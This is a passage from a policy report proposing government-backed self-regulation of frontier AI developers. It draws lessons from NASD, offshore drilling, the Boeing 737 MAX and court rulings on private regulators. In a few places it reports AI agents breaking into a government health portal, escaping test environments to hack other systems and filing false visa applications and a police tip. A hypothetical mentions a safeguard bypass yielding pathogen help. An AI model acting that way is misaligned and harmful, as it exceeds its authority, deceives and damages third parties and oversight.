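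The leading developers also disagree, which gives outsiders some protection. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, found that Google favors a government-supervised industry body to which developers would certify their own models. Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, while Meta rejects review before release. These companies would find it hard to agree on rules that burdened all of them, though they might more easily agree on rules that mostly burdened other companies.

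### Who should make decisions and hear appeals

The NASD already had outside directors, an obvious safeguard, before its reform. They represented investors and listed companies, but the bylaws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. The board also left much of its work to committees. Dealers dominated the committee that proposed trading rules, and member firms' representatives could stop staff from bringing a disciplinary case. The reforms therefore added outsiders to several important committees and took away the members' power to block cases.

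For AI, the main risk may be in the technical committees, where Thomas would have developers' staff write the audit rules. Those staff could draft the rules, but people with no financial interest in the outcome should approve the final version and any interpretation that affects a particular company's product. An independent board that met four times a year would probably never have seen the letter that damaged Hydrolevel.

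Companies that don't belong to the body need a right to appeal its decisions to someone outside it. When Hydrolevel complained to the engineering society, the McDonnell & Miller vice president had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stepped aside for the discussion, then helped draft part of the society's reply. The plastic pipe manufacturer appealed to the fire association's board, which refused to change the result because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

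An AI developer, member or not, should therefore be able to appeal to the supervising agency, which could overturn a decision that was unfair or had no technical basis. The agency should have to rule within weeks. Hydrolevel waited 11 years between the damaging letter and the Supreme Court's decision. A developer whose model was rejected shouldn't be allowed to release it during the appeal, since the body may have been right that the model is dangerous.

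### What members should be allowed to tell each other

The NASD's trading committee discussed the pricing convention almost four years before the academic study appeared, and published minutes could have alerted investors or the SEC. But traders enforced the convention by telephone, so the Justice Department insisted on recordings. An AI body could publish minutes with dangerous technical details removed, record its working meetings for the agency, and require members to log any other conversations about release dates or safety standards.

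The body should also have no power to suppress research it pays for. In one contract, the NASD kept the right, for a payment of $1,000, to stop an outside economist from publishing results.

However, openness lets competitors see who is breaking a convention and pressure them to stop. *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency* (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003) found that Nasdaq dealers were more likely to narrow spreads when they could do so anonymously. A developer that wants a stricter safety test should therefore be able to propose it to the agency in confidence, and the minutes could report the proposal without naming the company.

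The carmakers' agreement relied on each company telling the others what it planned to do, so limits on what members exchange would have made it harder to reach. Under such limits, AI developers could tell one another about past incidents, known flaws and safeguards that work, but not about future prices, launch dates or how far they planned to exceed a safety standard. These limits would also make peer supervision harder, because careful developers want assurance that their rivals will be careful too.

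A neutral intermediary can provide that assurance without revealing the plans. It would examine each developer's tests and tell the others only whether the developer had met the minimum. BMW could have learned that Daimler's cars were legal without learning the size of their tanks. But the intermediary has to reach its own conclusions. The engineering society that seemed neutral to Hydrolevel's customers had let someone who was helping a competitor write its answer. Assigning assessors at random, as Anthropic proposes, would make it harder for a developer to arrange a favorable or unfavorable assessment.

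### When joint rules should expire

An expiry date forces members to justify a restriction again, but only if someone is willing to refuse to renew it. Gomez criticizes a 1985 European exemption that let carmakers control, partly on safety grounds, who could sell and service their cars. When it expired after ten years, the Commission replaced it with a similar exemption, and did not open the market substantially until 2002. An expiry date would not have affected the Nasdaq convention, because it was unwritten.

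For AI, different rules should last for different lengths of time. An agreement to delay releases could end after 60 days unless the agency found fresh evidence of danger. A minimum safety test should stay in force until the body replaces it, because otherwise developers could remove the test by blocking its renewal. Auditors' certificates could last a year or two, so that newcomers regularly have a chance to win work from established firms.

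Daimler's escape from a €727 million fine suggests one more safeguard. American prosecutors already offer leniency to the first member of a criminal cartel to confess, and an AI law could extend this leniency to secret agreements about safety. Each developer would then have to worry that a rival might report the agreement first.

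## Building the government backstop

Repeat tests, appeals, expiry dates and published verdicts all depend on a public agency that does its part. For government to work as a backstop to peer supervision, five conditions have to hold:

1. An agency has a legal right to information, including information that developers would rather withhold.
2. Its staff can judge that information without relying on the industry's own analysis.
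3. A published rule states what obliges the agency to act, and how soon.
4. The agency can stop a release or withdraw a model within days.
5. Companies believe that it will.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission more or less met these conditions when it closed Peach Bottom, though it relied on outside engineers to report that operators were asleep. The agencies that oversaw offshore drilling and aircraft design also had the power to stop dangerous work, but they were short of staff, information or resolve and failed to prevent disasters.

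### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered smaller fines to companies in return for policing themselves. A company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can have the punitive part of its fine reduced. The reduction is 100 percent if the company found the violation through systematic checks, and 75 percent if it found it some other way.

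Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined whether companies kept such promises. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, and checked whether compliance improved after a plant made the commitment. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

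The result on surveillance supports having a strong backstop. The result on threats complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, in which companies regulate themselves honestly because they fear direct government regulation. Both results could hold if routine inspection puts steady pressure on every company, while a threat aimed at one company can push it into a promise it doesn't mean to keep. But the companies that needed a threat may have been less willing to regulate themselves to begin with, so the threat may have done no harm.

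The Joint Commitment compares badly on both counts. The government had recently restricted models from two of its six signatories, and no public inspector checks whether any of the six keeps its word. The plants in the study were also promising to obey existing legal limits, and AI has no equivalent federal standard.

### Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

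The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, which also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars in royalties from them. In the Gulf it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. It took many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the industry's standards and is also its main lobbying organization. In 1991 the agency considered requiring companies to adopt a complete system for managing safety. API wrote a voluntary version instead, and adoption was still voluntary when the rig exploded.

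*Deep Water* (2011), the final report of the presidential commission on the disaster, found that API's standards had increasingly reflected what every company could accept rather than the best practice available. It also found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

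A few days before the explosion, BP applied to change its plan for temporarily closing the well, and the agency approved the change the same day. The plan included a pressure test to show whether the well was sealed, but neither the government's rules nor API's standards covered how to carry out the test or interpret the result. The crew misread signs that the well was leaking and went ahead with the plan. An inspector checking the rig against the rules could have found nothing wrong with the test, because the industry had never written a standard for it.

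The commission recommended an independent safety regulator and an industry institute modeled on INPO. It wanted the institute to be separate from API, because a lobbying organization would have trouble criticizing its own members. But in 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API. The center shares good practice, collects safety data without naming companies, and accredits the firms that audit offshore operators, but it has no equivalent of INPO's graded inspections.

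The government went further than the industry. It split up the Minerals Management Service so that safety regulators no longer collected royalties. It made safety management systems compulsory from late 2010, and in 2013 it required operators to hire accredited auditors. API's center accredits those auditors, so the public rule partly depends on a body belonging to the industry's lobby. SAFA's plan to certify AI auditors would create the same dependence if a later law simply required developers to hire a SAFA-certified auditor.

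The effect of these reforms is hard to measure. GAO reported in 2016 that reorganizing the regulator had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. A National Academies committee found in 2023 that safety had improved, but unevenly across the industry. There has not been another blowout on that scale in American waters, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the chance of such a blowout was 1 in 40 each year before the reforms, and the reforms achieved nothing, the chance of going 16 years without one would still be about two in three.

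### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

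The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot and relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know about the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings then set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

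The delegated employees in effect worked for both Boeing and the FAA, but only Boeing paid their salaries. A House committee's 2020 investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also found cases where delegated employees knew of a safety problem and didn't tell the FAA.

The FAA hesitated even after it had the information. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying because it had warned pilots and was waiting for Boeing's fix. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

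A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and allows fines for anyone who interferes with them. It also restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against Boeing employees who act for the FAA.

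In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. This was a factory failure, so it doesn't test the new rules on design, but the FAA's response shows how a regulator can penalize a company that is too important to close. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month for about 21 months, which hurt Boeing but let airlines keep their existing planes. Barring an AI developer from new releases would work in a similar way.

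Boeing's delegated employees most resemble the internal safety teams in the Joint Commitment, because both work for the company they are supposed to check. If an AI law gives such a team any public role, the supervising agency should approve its members, and the law should require them to report serious problems directly to the agency.

### What the federal government can do about AI

CAISI would be the natural source of expert staff for a federal backstop, but its budget is only $10 million. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 25, or about two for each of a dozen developers, with nothing left for computing. Six specialists for each developer, the number of METR staff working inside Anthropic, would cost almost $29 million a year.

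The office has also been unstable. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, ABC News reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The head of the office's parent institute has been acting director since. The office stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A House committee had voted in June to establish the office by law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

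Control has moved towards the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the office's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now leads on AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to answer questions about the government's role. That period ends around February 12, 2027. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

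The task force has already claimed a right to information. After Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted false visa applications and a false police tip, the task force demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately and repair the harm. The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls the process "not optional" but doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or mention a penalty. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called the demand a striking assertion of federal authority, coming just weeks after the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

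Companies need a precise rule for reporting incidents. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, and told the government on September 10 through a public mailbox. But according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the US government still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports. A law on AI could start with a short list of events that companies must report, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to an outside system, and let the agency add to it.

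The federal government can also stop releases in practice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration regularly prevents them, on criteria it hasn't specified. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says that "what used to be an executive order is now a phone call". He doubts that this is quite constitutional, but thinks the developers won't sue, because that could endanger their share sales or their relations with the White House.

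Officials can act faster by phone than through any agency procedure, and their calls may have kept dangerous models off the market. But developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials allowed a model because they judged it safe or because they never examined it.

| Condition | Offshore drilling, 2010 | Aviation, 2018 | Federal oversight of AI, December 2026 |
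|---|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Yes | Yes, but Boeing withheld facts | A demand for incident reports, with no stated penalty |
| Capable staff | Too few | Too few, and dependent on Boeing | One small office without a permanent head |
| Stated trigger | Rules with gaps in them | Yes, an unsafe aircraft | None published |
| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | Export controls and informal pressure |
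| Credible will | Weak | Slow after the first crash | Strong at times, but unpredictable |

The developers disagree about which of these gaps Congress should fill. Khan explains that OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an underfunded office would delay releases without preventing any. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

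Under ARI's plan, government examiners would permanently do a share of the checking themselves, so that they could repeat private assessors' work. Every three months, and within four business days of any major change, developers would also report how far AI was automating their research. These reports would give officials some information about models that companies use only internally.

### States, Europe and the courts

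State laws give the public more binding rights than the federal government does, but they don't let anyone stop a release. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of the $2 billion earned by releasing a model three months early in the earlier example. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. California has also adopted a system of licensed private assessors, according to Leicht.

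Khan warns that a federal law could cancel state rules on the day it passed, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal agency certified that its replacement was working.

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

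The investigations would test the law's reach. The law exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the hacking incidents. If they are right, the EU could restrict a finished model but not the tests in which much of the harm in 2026 occurred. A European ban would also leave the model on sale in the United States, though few developers would want to lose the European market.

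Courts offer another route when regulators don't act. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices, and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the defendants' conduct. A judge would also have to decide which models are too dangerous to develop, with no technical staff and only the evidence the two sides present. The suit could still produce useful information if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

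### How much power a private body can hold

A supervised SRO would fill some of these gaps, but American courts limit the public power that Congress can give a private organization. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for all the others. Four years later it upheld a new coal law, under which producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the private body is subordinate to a public one.

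Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, used this principle against FINRA. FINRA had ordered Alpine to stop charging customers certain fees, then accused it of disobeying and began a fast procedure to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case, and Alpine argued that it would be out of business by the time of that review.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue, although one judge would have halted all of it. The court did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

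Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps to run, because the company only advises and a public commission decides. The Court also told three appeals courts to reconsider their rulings on a private body that Congress created to police horse racing. One had found the body's enforcement powers unconstitutional, and the other two had upheld its structure. Private bodies can therefore propose and advise, but it remains uncertain how far they can punish on their own.

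The safest arrangement for an AI body is for severe penalties, such as a ban on operating, to take effect only when the agency confirms them. Such a ban closely resembles Alpine's expulsion. A hold of a few days on one model does much less damage to a large company, so a court might accept it without prior review. Congress shouldn't rely on that, and could require the agency to confirm or cancel every hold within days. A developer facing a $5 billion fine would probably also claim the right to a jury, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to one before the SEC can fine them.

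### A flaw found ten days before release

Suppose a peer review ends on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the developer plans to release its model on Thursday, March 11. The reviewers have found a way around the safeguards that gets the model to give detailed help with making a pathogen. The developer refuses to delay the release, saying that the attack is unrealistic and the information is available elsewhere.

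Under the Joint Commitment, the reviewer would have to be the developer's own external auditor, since the document doesn't provide for peer review. The developer should have an auditor by March. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work.

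The auditor would report the flaw to the board committee, which could ask management to wait. But the committee would not have to meet before March 11, and the auditor would not have to tell the government. The task force's reporting demand covers incidents, and nothing has happened outside the company yet. If someone told the White House anyway, an official could phone the chief executive.

Under SAFA as reported, the auditor would hold a SAFA certificate and apply SAFA's standards, so the finding would carry more weight. If its rules allowed, SAFA could embarrass the developer by publishing the finding. The release would still go ahead unless the founding companies agree by contract to let SAFA hold back a model.

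Under Thomas's proposal, the SRO could block the release, and the agency could sue if the SRO did nothing. The proposal doesn't include a timetable for a dispute like this one, so Congress would have to set one. The last column below gives possible statutory deadlines, under which the model would stay off the market until the agency ruled.

| Date | Joint Commitment | SAFA as reported | Supervised SRO with deadlines |
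|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Auditor tells the company | Certified auditor tells the company, and perhaps SAFA | Reviewers send the finding and a repeatable test to the SRO and the agency |
| March 3 | No deadline | No deadline | Developer answers in writing |
| March 5 | Board committee may meet | SAFA may object | A panel without rivals on it imposes or refuses a hold |
| March 8 | White House may intervene if it knows | White House may intervene if it knows | Agency repeats the test and confirms or cancels the hold |
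| March 10 | Management decides | Management decides | If the developer defies the hold, the agency asks a court to enforce it |
| March 11 | Release | Release | Release only if the agency has cleared the model |

The agency would rule on March 8 even if the panel had refused a hold or failed to decide, so that the industry body couldn't clear a dangerous model by doing nothing. It could meet that date only if it already had access to the model and employed staff who knew it. If it had to request access on March 5, it would spend the weekend negotiating for it. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, but would want evidence that the agency's own staff had reproduced the flaw.

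If the agency found the objection unfounded on March 8, the developer could still release on time and would lose nothing. If the reviewers had waited until March 10, each day the agency spent checking would cost the developer about $22 million, assuming again that the model earns $2 billion in three months. Reviewers should therefore have to report a serious finding as soon as they confirm it, rather than save it for the final report.

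ARI's emergency power would cover cases that arise too late for this timetable. A senior official could halt a release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. In the scenario, an order issued on the evening of March 10 would give the government until the evening of March 13 to prepare its case.

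### Capture and political use

A backstop can fail because its officials favor the industry. The Minerals Management Service depended on oil companies for expertise and collected revenue from their drilling. An AI agency could also come to depend on developers for expertise, since few people outside those companies understand frontier models, and its staff may hope to work for a developer later.

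Leicht proposes placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the developers, with a direct line to officials, so that the government needs fewer staff. He also argues that outside evaluators would keep their expertise whichever department won control of AI policy, whereas a department that lost might be reluctant to share its own. He accepts that evaluators can grow too close to the developers and that the government would need some staff to oversee them. Rotating the evaluators and having the agency pay them would help.

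Officials can also use a backstop for political ends. ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, though others think being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention. An administration could also block a model because it disliked the company's politics. If the criteria were unpublished, the company would struggle to prove this and might be afraid to try.

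Rules that keep the agency from favoring a developer usually also keep it from treating one unfairly. The agency should apply the same published tests to every developer, give written reasons for each hold and each clearance, and publish those reasons once security allows. A court should review every hold quickly. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would help only if judges enforced them, and the Supreme Court has become more willing to let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies.

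An agency's inaction is harder to challenge in court than a bad order, because courts usually let agencies choose when to enforce the law. Courts are much more willing to intervene when a statute requires an agency to do a particular thing by a particular date. If Congress required the March 8 ruling in the scenario and let state attorneys general sue over a missed deadline, an official could not protect a favored developer simply by failing to rule.
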